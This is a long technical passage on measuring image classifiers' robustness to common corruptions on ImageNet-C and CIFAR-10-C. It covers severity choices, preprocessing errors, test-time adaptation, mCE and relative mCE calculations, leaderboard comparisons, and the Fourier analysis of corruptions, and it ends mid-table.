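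Stating the number of corruptions isn't enough, because two sets of 15 can differ. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports CIFAR-10-C results on 15 corruptions, but with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the standard set's Gaussian noise and frost. Ford and colleagues used the same 15, which include five blurs instead of four and three weather corruptions instead of four.

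Changing one of the corruptions can reverse a close result. In Ford and colleagues' tests on this set, a network trained with mild Gaussian noise averaged 81.2% and an adversarially trained network 80.9%. The noise-trained network was more than nine points ahead on speckle noise, but over the other 14 corruptions it averaged 80.5% and the adversarially trained network 80.9%.

On ImageNet-C, Yin and colleagues tested only 12 corruptions because of a software problem with the other three (motion blur, snow and frost). The three noise corruptions therefore made up a quarter of their average instead of a fifth. Their ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 50.9% accuracy, and a copy trained with Gaussian noise averaged 57.4%, a gain of 6.5 points. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on each noise corruption, but by an average of only about 0.3 points on the other nine. If noise training had made no difference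 on the three missing corruptions, the gain over all 15 would have been 5.2 points.

Averages by category have the same weakness. Hendrycks and Dietterich count brightness as weather, while Wang and colleagues list it under digital corruptions. Brightness is one of the easiest corruptions, so including it usually raises the "weather" score.

An unusual set of corruptions seldom shows in the average. It shows as soon as the authors publish accuracy for each corruption by name.

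### Which severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol uses all five severities, but most work on test-time adaptation uses only severity 5. The clean-trained CIFAR-10 network that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested has an error of 26.5% averaged over the five severities and 43.5% at severity 5. Comparing one paper's all-severity score with another's severity-5 score would therefore show a large difference even between equally robust models.

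Difficulty at severity 5 varies by corruption. Maharana and colleagues report that WideResNet-28 has an error of 9.3% on brightness and 72.9% on impulse noise at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C. Difficulty also varies by dataset, because CIFAR-10-C uses milder settings. On contrast at severity 5, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network had 9.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, even with the corruption applied in memory, while their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 85.7% on CIFAR-10-C.

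It is unclear whether severity 5 is a fair test, because the correct label may no longer apply to the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". If the damage has wiped out the object, a wrong prediction doesn't show a weakness in the classifier, and a right one may come from the background or from luck.

Leaving out severity 5, as SwordBench does, raises the average accuracy of Guha Majumdar and Saha's network from 73.5% to 77.7%. Testers can easily check whether the labels still hold by asking a few people to label a random sample of severity-5 images without showing them the originals. Where people often mislabel the images, it makes sense to report severity 5 separately. Dropping it without comment would make the score look better for a reason unrelated to the model.

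Ford and colleagues number the severities from 0 to 4 in their detailed CIFAR-10-C results but from 1 to 5 in their ImageNet-C results. On the 1-to-5 scale, "Contrast-4" therefore means severity 5 for CIFAR-10-C and severity 4 for ImageNet-C.

### Image size, cropping and file layout

The standard ImageNet-C images are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Testers usually prepare clean ImageNet photographs by resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels and then cutting out the central 224 by 224 pixels. Applying this routine to ImageNet-C enlarges each side by 14%, which smooths the noise and pixel edges, and then cuts away about 23% of the image's area. The ImageNet-C files need neither step, but the clean images need both so that the clean and corrupted versions show the same part of the scene.

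Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply a 64-by-64-pixel edition and one for networks such as Inception v3, which normally takes 299-pixel images. Many newer models take still larger images, say 384 pixels wide. Testers can enlarge the 224-pixel files for these models, which keeps the damage in proportion but gives the model softer images than those it trained on. They can instead run the corruption code on 384-pixel images, but this makes some corruptions milder. For example, the radius of the widest defocus blur is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 2.6% of the width of a 384-pixel one.

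When the corruptions run in memory, the tester should crop the image, apply the corruption, and only then standardise the pixel values for the model. The corruption functions divide by 255 themselves, so if an earlier step has already scaled the values to between 0 and 1, most of the images come out almost black. This mistake shows up as very low accuracy even at severity 1.

Each CIFAR-10-C corruption is a single array of 50,000 images, with the 10,000 test images at severity 1, then the same 10,000 at severity 2, and so on up to severity 5. A tester who measures severity 5 on the first 10,000 images instead of the last 10,000 will get a score suspiciously close to clean accuracy.

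ImageNet-C stores its images in folders nested by corruption, then severity, then class. Testing software usually numbers the classes by the alphabetical order of the folder names. If the model uses a different numbering, accuracy drops to about 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes.

The number of images also varies. According to Maharana and colleagues, the standard set-up for continual adaptation uses 5,000 ImageNet-C images per corruption, not all 50,000. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 points with 5,000 images and 0.2 points with 50,000, so a one-point change on a single corruption could easily be chance with the smaller sample.

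### Frozen models and models that adapt

A frozen model uses the same parameters for every test image, while test-time adaptation updates the model during the test. The simplest adaptation method uses batch normalisation.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, each layer computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages, which it uses in an ordinary test. Corruption makes those averages wrong for the test images. Low contrast, for instance, shrinks the differences between pixels, so many features vary less than they did in training.

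The remedy is to recompute the mean and standard deviation from the test images, which needs no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. In Maharana and colleagues' comparison, this cut the error at severity 5 from 43.5% to 20.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 82.0% to 65.2% on ImageNet-C.

A second method, entropy minimisation, goes further and trains the model on the test images. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

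$$H(p)=-\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model assigns to class *c*. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. After each batch, TENT slightly adjusts the normalisation layers to lower the entropy, which makes the model more confident. Because the formula doesn't use the correct label, TENT reinforces confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers. In Maharana and colleagues' figures, TENT had 62.5% error on ImageNet-C, better than recomputed statistics alone, and 20.7% on CIFAR-10-C, very slightly worse.

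#### Why the scores are not comparable

A frozen model's prediction for an image depends only on the model and that image, while an adapting model's prediction also depends on the rest of the batch and on all the images that came before. An adapting model also trains, without labels, on the same corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich ask people not to train on. An error of 20% for an adapting model and 25% for a frozen one therefore doesn't show that the first model is more robust.

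Some methods also use labels. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies models that can obtain the correct labels of a few test images. With one label per batch of 64, its method reached 53.3% error on a continuous stream of ImageNet-C images, compared with 56.9% for the best method tested without labels.

Even two adapted scores may come from different networks. The lowest CIFAR-10-C error in Maharana and colleagues' comparison is 12.6%, for a method that runs on a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the WideResNet-28 used by most of the other methods. Part of the lead may come from the transformer, and the same transformer's frozen score is needed to tell how much.

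It is easy to adapt a model by accident, because a network left in training mode instead of test mode uses the statistics of each test batch. Its score can then be mistaken for an excellent frozen score, for example about 20% error at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C instead of 43.5%. Running the test twice with different batch sizes exposes the mistake, because a frozen model gives the same answers both times, apart from tiny rounding differences.

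#### Batch size and class order

A mean and standard deviation computed from a few images are unreliable. Maharana and colleagues find that methods based on batch statistics generally need batches of at least 64 images, although NOTE, which partly normalises each image by itself, can work with one image at a time. Batches of 200 are standard on CIFAR-10-C. A method tuned on batches that large may fail on a device that must classify each photograph as it is taken.

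The mix of classes in a batch also matters. In most benchmark runs the images arrive in random order, so each batch contains many classes, but a camera on a car records the same kinds of object for many frames in a row. If nearly every image in a batch shows a truck, recomputing the statistics removes some of what the trucks have in common, which the classifier needs to recognise them. Some researchers test for this by controlling how strongly each batch is dominated by a few classes.

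This problem can arise by accident with ImageNet-C. Each class folder holds 50 images at a given corruption and severity, so if a program reads the folders in order without shuffling, a batch of 64 contains only two or three classes. A frozen model scores the same in any order, but a model that adapts during testing may do far worse.

#### Long streams and resets

The tester must also decide whether to restore the original model before each new corruption. Huzaifa and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet-C both ways, and the table gives the average error (%).

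| Method | Reset at each corruption | One continuous stream |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| CoTTA, which regularly restores some original weights | 61.5 | 69.8 |
| SAR, which seeks solutions that small changes don't upset | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| ETA, which learns only from reliable predictions | 52.0 | 56.9 |
| WISE-ATTA, with one label per batch | 51.6 | 53.3 |

TENT beats CoTTA by 4.6 points with resets but loses to it by 1.1 points without them, as TENT's errors build up over the stream of corruptions. On Gaussian noise, which comes first, TENT's error is 70.8% in both set-ups. On shot noise, which comes second, its error is lower without resets (63.9% against 69.0%), presumably because the model has just adapted to a similar corruption. On JPEG compression, which comes last, its error is 74.9% without resets and 47.6% with them.

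Test-time adaptation does more harm on longer streams. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the 15 corruptions, which is higher than the error of the unadapted model.

The corruptions nearly always come in the same fixed order, unlike real conditions. Some newer tests change gradually from one corruption to the next, or vary how long each lasts. Few methods have results with varying durations, and those results are generally worse.

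Published results for the same method can differ widely even when the descriptions are similar. For a continuous stream with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Maharana and colleagues list TENT at 62.5% and CoTTA at 56.2%, while Huzaifa and colleagues list 70.9% and 69.8%. The survey takes its figures from original papers and earlier comparisons. Differences in the number of images per corruption, the batch size and the learning rate could all contribute to the gap, so comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing them across studies.

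Adaptation can also make results worse outside the mild conditions that Guha Majumdar and Saha identified. Maharana and colleagues report that both TENT and recomputed statistics did worse than a frozen network on photographs of streets in bad weather. They explain that this network uses layer normalisation, which works on each image separately, so methods built around batch statistics have nothing to correct.

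### What a report must state

- **Images:** the published files (and which edition) or corruptions applied in memory, with the version of the code.
- **Corruptions:** the name of each one, with the model's accuracy on it.
- **Severities:** which of the five, with a separate score for severity 5.
- **Size:** the image size at which the corruption happened, the size the model received, any cropping, and the number of images per corruption.
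- **Clean accuracy:** the same model's score on undamaged images with the same crop.
- **Training:** any training or tuning on the test corruptions or on close relatives of them.
- **Baseline:** the reference model behind any relative score, such as mCE.
- **Adaptation:** whether the model stayed frozen. If it adapted, the frozen score of the same network, the batch size, the order of classes and corruptions, the length of the stream, any resets and any labels.

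## Computing the scores

A full run of the standard suite gives 76 error rates per model, one on clean images and one for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Researchers reduce these to one or two figures in several ways, and the choice of method can change which model scores better.

### Average corrupted accuracy

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Average corrupted accuracy is

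$$1-\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}$$

The unnormalized mean corruption error is the average error over all corruptions and severities, weighted equally. It needs no reference model, but it does not adjust for how difficult each corruption is. An error of 60% would be good for an older network on heavy noise but very poor on a small change of brightness.

### Corruption error and mCE

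Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing the model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network, on the same corruption:

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors (CEs), multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and a perfect model scores 0. A model that got every image wrong would score about 129, because AlexNet gets some images right.

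AlexNet's errors are fixed, so nobody needs to run it again. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them to six decimal places. The table gives them rounded, next to Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for ResNet-50. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%), approximate | ResNet-50 relative CE |
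|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
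| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelate | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| Mean | 78.9 | 76.7 | 61 | 105.0 |

On JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error is 60.7% and ResNet-50's CE is 77, so ResNet-50's error is 0.77 × 60.7, or 46.7%.

### Relative mCE

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, clean ones included. Relative mCE tries to remove that effect by subtracting each network's clean error first:

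$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

With JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rises 22.8 points, from 23.9% on clean images to 46.7%. AlexNet's rises 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. The ratio of these increases is 1.33, which agrees with the published 132% apart from rounding. So ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on this corruption but loses more accuracy relative to clean images.

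Hendrycks and Dietterich's printed formula omits the brackets, but Wang and colleagues include them. A reader who subtracts the clean error once, instead of at each severity, would get 81 for JPEG instead of 132 and wrongly conclude that ResNet-50 had improved.

Relative mCE is not enough on its own, because it favors models that have little accuracy to lose. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9% on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is 0, the same as that of a perfectly stable classifier.

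### ResNet-50 against DenseNet-121

DenseNet-121 is a network of the same period in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich report these scores, all of them better when lower:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

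ResNet-50 is 1.7 points more accurate than DenseNet-121 on clean images, but DenseNet-121 does better on corrupted images and loses less accuracy from clean to corrupted. Multiplying each mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% gives a rough average error on corrupted images of 60.5% for ResNet-50 and 57.9% for DenseNet-121, a difference of 2.6 points.

By these estimates, DenseNet-121 makes fewer mistakes overall than ResNet-50 only when at least about two in five images are corrupted, if the corruptions resemble the benchmark's mixture.

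### Had robustness barely changed?

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. Relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0 and was about 123 for two of the VGG networks built in between. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE fell mostly because clean accuracy improved, and that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed, though the caption of their chart suggests that it declined.

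The averages in the larger table support this. Corruption raised AlexNet's error by about 35 points (from 43.5% to 78.9%) and ResNet-50's by about 37 (from 23.9% to 61%).

The conclusion that robustness barely changed holds only if losses are counted in percentage points. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean images and 21.1% of corrupted ones correctly, so it kept about 37% of its accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept about half. Robustness did improve when measured as the share of accuracy kept, which is also a valid measure.

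The conclusion also covers only one line of networks. The same paper gives relative mCEs of 84.6 for DenseNet-161 and 80.1 for ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet. Those networks' performance on corrupted images improved by more than their clean accuracy would explain.

### CIFAR-10-C has no agreed baseline

AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C mean nothing for 32-pixel images of ten classes, and no other network has taken its place. Papers have filled the gap in different ways, often under the same name:

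- *AugMix* (2019), which introduces a data augmentation method, reports plain average error on CIFAR-10-C and AlexNet-based mCE on ImageNet-C.
- *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline that is always wrong, so its "mCE" is a plain average error. It also averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15.
- *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) calls the plain error mCE and the plain rise above clean error relative mCE.
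- Yin and colleagues divide by the errors of their own ordinary network, a WideResNet without special training.

An ordinary network has an "mCE" of about 25 by the second definition and exactly 100 by the last.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", including one that is always wrong. But Yin and colleagues' results on their version of CIFAR-10-C show that the choice of baseline can determine how classifiers rank.

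| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corrupted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26 | 77.28 | 18.98 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 93.69 | 82.92 | 10.77 | 98.31 |
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 80.95 | 6.30 | 108.25 |
| Low-pass filter in front of the network | 92.35 | 82.99 | 9.36 | 89.24 |
| AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes | 96.93 | 86.13 | 10.80 | 63.76 |

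The adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy than the ordinary one, 81% against 77%, but a worse mCE, 108 against 100. It also has by far the smallest drop. Noise augmentation and the low-pass filter have nearly the same average accuracy, but their mCEs differ by nine points.

#### Why the two scores disagree

Two corruptions are enough to see the cause:

| Corruption | Ordinary error (%) | Adversarially trained error (%) | Change (points) | Ratio |
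|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.07 | 12.95 | +7.88 | 2.55 |
| Impulse noise | 45.72 | 31.19 | −14.53 | 0.68 |

The adversarially trained network gains almost twice as many points of accuracy on impulse noise as it loses on brightness, so the two together raise its average accuracy. In the mCE, however, its brightness ratio of 2.55 adds 10.4 points, while its impulse noise ratio of 0.68 subtracts only 2.1. The mCE divides by the baseline's error, which is 5.07% on brightness and 45.72% on impulse noise, so each point of error on brightness counts nine times as much. On ImageNet-C, where the baseline is AlexNet, the factor is only 1.6 because AlexNet has high error on every corruption.

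Without brightness, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 97.7, slightly better than the ordinary network's. Brightness barely harms this network, whose error is 12.75% on clean images and 12.95% on brightened ones. Its brightness ratio of 2.55 is almost entirely due to poor clean accuracy. Fog also raises the network's mCE, with a ratio of 2.73.

A low baseline error also makes the score sensitive to small changes in that error. If the ordinary network's error on brightness had been 4% instead of 5.07%, as might happen with a different training run, the adversarially trained network's mCE would have risen by another 4.6 points, even though that network was the same.

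If the adversarially trained network is used as the baseline instead, it scores 100 and the ordinary network scores about 120. Each network looks worse when the other is the baseline, so the mCE can't show which is more robust. Average accuracy doesn't depend on a baseline, so it always ranks the two networks in the same order, but it favours the one that does better on the hard corruptions. Whether that is the right preference depends on which corruptions the user expects.

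### What averaging over severities hides

All these scores first add up a model's errors over the five severities. Suppose that on blurred images model A has errors of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90% from severity 1 to 5, and model B has 30, 35, 40, 45 and 60%. Both average 42%, so they get the same CE, although A is the better choice for slightly blurred photographs and B for badly blurred ones.

Real models do cross over in this way, as Ford and colleagues' ordinary and noise-trained networks did on the contrast files of ImageNet-C.

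*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on pictures of 100 ImageNet classes made with an image generator. The pictures were gradually altered by one of 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog or a painting style. As the painting style grew stronger, the ranking of architectures changed. A standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other models when the change was slight and worse when it was strong. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength.

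ViT led on lightly painted images, but its relative corruption error averaged over all shifts and strengths was the worst of the five architectures, 0.926 against 0.574 for the best. Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength.

They also record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model gets it wrong. Under the painting style, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed on many images at about the same strength, while DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, failed more gradually.

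These images are generated, not taken from ImageNet-C, and the generator may change more than the intended feature. They show that rankings can depend on strength, but not how often this happens on ImageNet-C. Failure points would also need careful interpretation on ImageNet-C because, as the elastic corruption shows, a higher severity isn't always a stronger version of the same damage.

Some papers save computing time by leaving out some severity levels. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) computes its "mCE" from only severities 2 and 5 and warns that the result isn't directly comparable with published mCE scores.

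### How the leaderboards rank models

Two public leaderboards use these datasets, with different scores and different rules for entry.

The benchmark's own list, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, ranks methods by mCE on ImageNet-C and also shows their clean error. It is limited to ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and tested at 224 by 224 pixels, so differences should come from the training method or changes to the network. The lowest mCE is 53.6, for a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. A separate column marks such combinations.

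Even with these rules, the entries have different baselines. The list gives the ordinary ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, but the one in *AugMix* has 80.6, with the same clean error of 23.9%. Patch Uniform, which adds noise to random patches of the training images, has an mCE of 74.3, which is 2.4 points better than the list's baseline but 6.3 points better than the ordinary ResNet-50 trained alongside it. The list's notes warn about this. A gap of two or three points between methods from different papers may therefore come more from how each group trained its networks than from the methods.

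RobustBench ranks classifiers by their mean accuracy over corruption types and severities, with no baseline (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Its home page mentions CIFAR-10-C, and the software package's page also has tables for CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Each table shows clean accuracy next to the score.

| RobustBench table | Top entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Ordinary network's corrupted accuracy (%) |
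|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-18-2, compressed and combined | 96.56 | 92.78 | 73.46 |
| CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet-18-2, compressed and combined | 79.93 | 71.08 | not listed |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT Base, a vision transformer | 81.38 | 67.55 | 39.48 |

RobustBench allows any architecture. DeiT Base leads the ordinary ResNet-50 by 28 points, but the two models differ in architecture, training method and size, so the lead can't be credited to any one of these.

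The choice of score matters most on CIFAR-10-C. One adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of only 85.32% there, more than nine points below the ordinary network, but is more accurate on corrupted images (76.78% against 73.46%). An mCE with the ordinary network as baseline could easily reverse that ranking, as it did in Yin and colleagues' results.

On ImageNet-C the two scores are nearly the same. Dividing RobustBench's average error by AlexNet's 78.9% gives 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50, 64.2 for AugMix and 68.7 for a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images. The benchmark's own list gives 76.7, 65.3 and 69.3 for these models.

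Croce and colleagues report that they corrected their ImageNet-C procedure in May 2022 by removing unnecessary resizing and cropping, which swapped the top two places in the ranking. In the same month they added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of more realistic corruptions that account for a scene's depth, but the ranking still depends only on ImageNet-C.

The newest entries in RobustBench's corruption tables date from 2022, although its tables for adversarial attacks include work from 2024. The top corruption entry is the best model submitted, but better ones may exist.

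### Which scores to report together

Clean accuracy and average corrupted accuracy over the standard 15 corruptions belong together in any summary, because they show how well the model does on each kind of image and the drop is simply the difference between them. The drop alone is as misleading as relative mCE, since a poor model can have a small drop.

On ImageNet-C, mCE computed with the published AlexNet errors is worth reporting alongside average error, because much of the earlier literature uses it. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both. On CIFAR-10-C, mCE adds little and makes the score depend on the baseline. Papers that still report it should include the baseline's error on each corruption.

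If the model was trained on noise, a second average that leaves out the noise corruptions is useful. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* reports both averages for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100-C. Training with one type of random noise cut the average error over 19 corruptions from 51.33% to 45.64%. Over the 15 that aren't noise, the error went from 46.19% to 46.28%, so the whole gain came from the noise corruptions.

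The most useful addition is the full table of 75 errors, one for each corruption and severity. RobustBench's software saves this table automatically when it runs the corruption test. With the table and the clean error, a reader can recompute every score described here with any baseline and look up the errors at the severity that matches their own images.

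## Sorting the corruptions into low, middle and high frequencies

Neither benchmark officially sorts its corruptions by frequency, and researchers' own lists differ. Two lists that cover all 15 standard corruptions agree on 11 and disagree on snow, elastic, pixelate and JPEG. A claim such as "robust to high-frequency corruptions" therefore depends on how the researchers measured frequency and which cutoffs they chose.

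### The Fourier transform of an image

For one colour channel *x* of *n* × *n* pixels, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$\mathcal{F}(x)[u,v]=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x[a,b]\;e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/n}$$

Here *a* and *b* give a pixel's position, while *u* and *v* count how many times a stripe pattern repeats across the width and down the height. Each result is a complex number whose size is the strength of the pattern and whose angle, the phase, gives the position of the light bands. The transform turns the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 channel into 1,024 of these numbers and is exactly reversible.

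On a 32-pixel grid, 17 cycles to the right look the same as 15 cycles to the left, so *u* and *v* run from −15 to 16. The overall frequency of a pattern is

$$f=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$$

Slanted patterns can exceed 16 cycles on this measure. A one-pixel checkerboard has *u* = *v* = 16, so its frequency is about 22.6. Pictures of spectra usually show zero frequency in the centre and the highest frequencies in the corners.

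The number at (0, 0) is the sum of all the pixels, so it depends only on the average brightness. The transform of a sum of two images is the sum of their transforms. The energy of an image (the sum of its squared pixel values) equals the sum of the squared strengths divided by *n*². These facts are enough to work out the spectra of simple corruptions by hand.

The striped image used earlier, with columns alternating between 200 and 40, has only two non-zero numbers in its transform. One represents the average of 120, and the other, at *u* = 16 and *v* = 0, represents the stripes.

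### Why "high" is a relative term

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, so broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of AI-generated training images, gives the usual approximation for the strength at frequency *f*:

$$S(f)\propto f^{-\alpha}$$

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) gives α as about 2 for CIFAR-10. In photographs, α is typically 2 for squared strength, which means about 1 for strength. The calculations below assume that strength falls exactly as 1/*f*, so a pattern with 16 cycles has 1/16 of the strength of a one-cycle pattern and 1/256 of its energy.

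Gaussian noise, by contrast, is equally strong at every frequency on average. It counts as a high-frequency corruption because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. For this reason, Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" only relative to natural images.

Suppose a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring clipping, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5 is weaker than the photograph below about 26 cycles per image and stronger above that. The highest horizontal or vertical frequency is 112 cycles per image. At severity 1, the noise is weaker than the photograph at all but the finest slanted patterns.

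The 1/*f* rule describes photographs and may not fit other images. Image generators often produce too much high-frequency content, according to earlier work cited in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. Tests on generated images should therefore start by measuring the spectrum of the clean images.

### Two ways to measure a corruption

#### The spectrum of the difference

Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image *X* from its corrupted copy *C*(*X*), transform the difference, and average the strengths over all the CIFAR-10 validation images:

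$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)[u,v]|\,\big]$$

They plot this for every corruption at severity 3. To reduce each plot to one number, they compute the share of the difference's energy that passes a high-pass filter *H*, and average it over all images and all five severities:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

The filter has a bandwidth of 27, so it keeps a 27 by 27 square of frequencies centred on the highest one. It therefore keeps a pattern only if the absolute values of *u* and *v* are both at least 3.

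The cut-off is low, at 3 cycles on a scale that reaches 16, so most patterns of middling fineness count as high.

The filter also removes every exactly horizontal or vertical pattern, however fine. If a corruption deleted only the one-pixel stripes in the example above, its high-frequency share would be zero. The effect is milder in real images because they contain patterns at many angles, but square edges like those from pixelation have much of their energy in the horizontal and vertical directions.

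Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, use the same ratio to rank the ImageNet-C corruptions from low to high frequency. They compute it on 5,000 images with a circular filter, which has the same cutoff in every direction. They give the filter's size as 56 without saying whether that is a radius or a diameter. On a 224-pixel image, white noise would score about 80% if it is the radius and 95% if it is the diameter. Scores from different filters are therefore not comparable, even when the filters rank the corruptions in the same order.

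#### The spectrum of the corrupted image

Sun and colleagues transform the corrupted image itself, without subtracting the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X))[u,v]|\,\big]$$

They average over the validation images, compare the plots with the plot for clean images, and group the corruptions whose plots look alike.

The difference spectrum shows how much a corruption changed each frequency, but not whether it added or removed detail. The spectrum of the corrupted image shows this, but it doesn't show changes that only move things around, because movement affects the phase of a frequency and not its strength.

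### Four cases worked by hand

#### Brightness

Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the number at (0, 0). The high-frequency share is therefore 0%.

The benchmark's brightness corruption keeps hue and saturation fixed, so it can add different amounts to the red, green and blue channels. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gains 0.1 in red, 0.05 in green and 0.025 in blue. Clipping also limits the gain in bright areas. The change to the image therefore follows its areas of colour and light, which are mostly broad.

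#### Contrast

If μ is the average and *c* the share of contrast kept, as before, the difference is

$$x'-x=-(1-c)(x-\mu)$$

The contrast corruption adds a scaled-down, inverted copy of the photograph, with its average removed, to the original. The copy's spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's at every severity. Under the 1/*f* rule, about 27% of the copy's energy passes the filter of Yin and colleagues.

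Contrast counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. It weakens every pattern by the same proportion, so at *c* = 0.4, broad shading and fine fur both keep 40% of their strength.

#### Blur

Blurring multiplies the strength of each pattern by a factor that is 1 at zero frequency and falls towards 0 for fine patterns. For a Gaussian blur of width σ pixels, the strength of the difference is roughly

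$$\frac{1-e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/n^2}}{f}$$

Gaussian blur changes a photograph most at about 0.25*n*/σ cycles per image, where *n* is the image width and σ is the blur's standard deviation, both in pixels. The change is small at low frequencies because the blur has little effect on them, and small at very high frequencies because photographs contain little detail there.

At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, where σ is 1, the difference between the blurred and clean images peaks at about 8 of 16 cycles. In ImageNet-C, the peak moves from 57 of 112 cycles at severity 1 to 19 at severity 3 and 9 at severity 5, so a stronger blur of the same kind is a lower-frequency corruption. An extreme blur leaves only the average colour, and the difference is then the same as for a complete loss of contrast.

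#### Noise

White noise gives each pixel an independent random change with an average of zero, so its expected energy is the same at all 1,024 frequencies. The filter keeps 27² of the 32², so the share is

$$\frac{27^2}{32^2}=\frac{729}{1024}\approx 71\%$$

Shot noise is stronger in bright areas, but its draws are still independent and average zero, so its spectrum is flat too. Impulse noise has an almost flat spectrum. It replaces some values with 0 or 1, which pulls the picture slightly towards mid-grey, like a small loss of contrast, but this part accounts for less than 2% of the energy of the difference between the corrupted and clean images at CIFAR-10-C's heaviest setting. Clipping has a similar effect on heavy Gaussian noise, because black pixels can only get lighter and white ones only darker.

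#### A sideways shift

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes the phase of each frequency but not its strength, apart from effects at the picture's borders. Subtracting the original from the shifted picture still leaves bright and dark lines along outlines. This table compares the shift with the other cases, for 32-pixel images that follow the 1/*f* rule.

| Change | Share of the difference that passes the filter | Fine detail in the changed image |
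|---|---|---|
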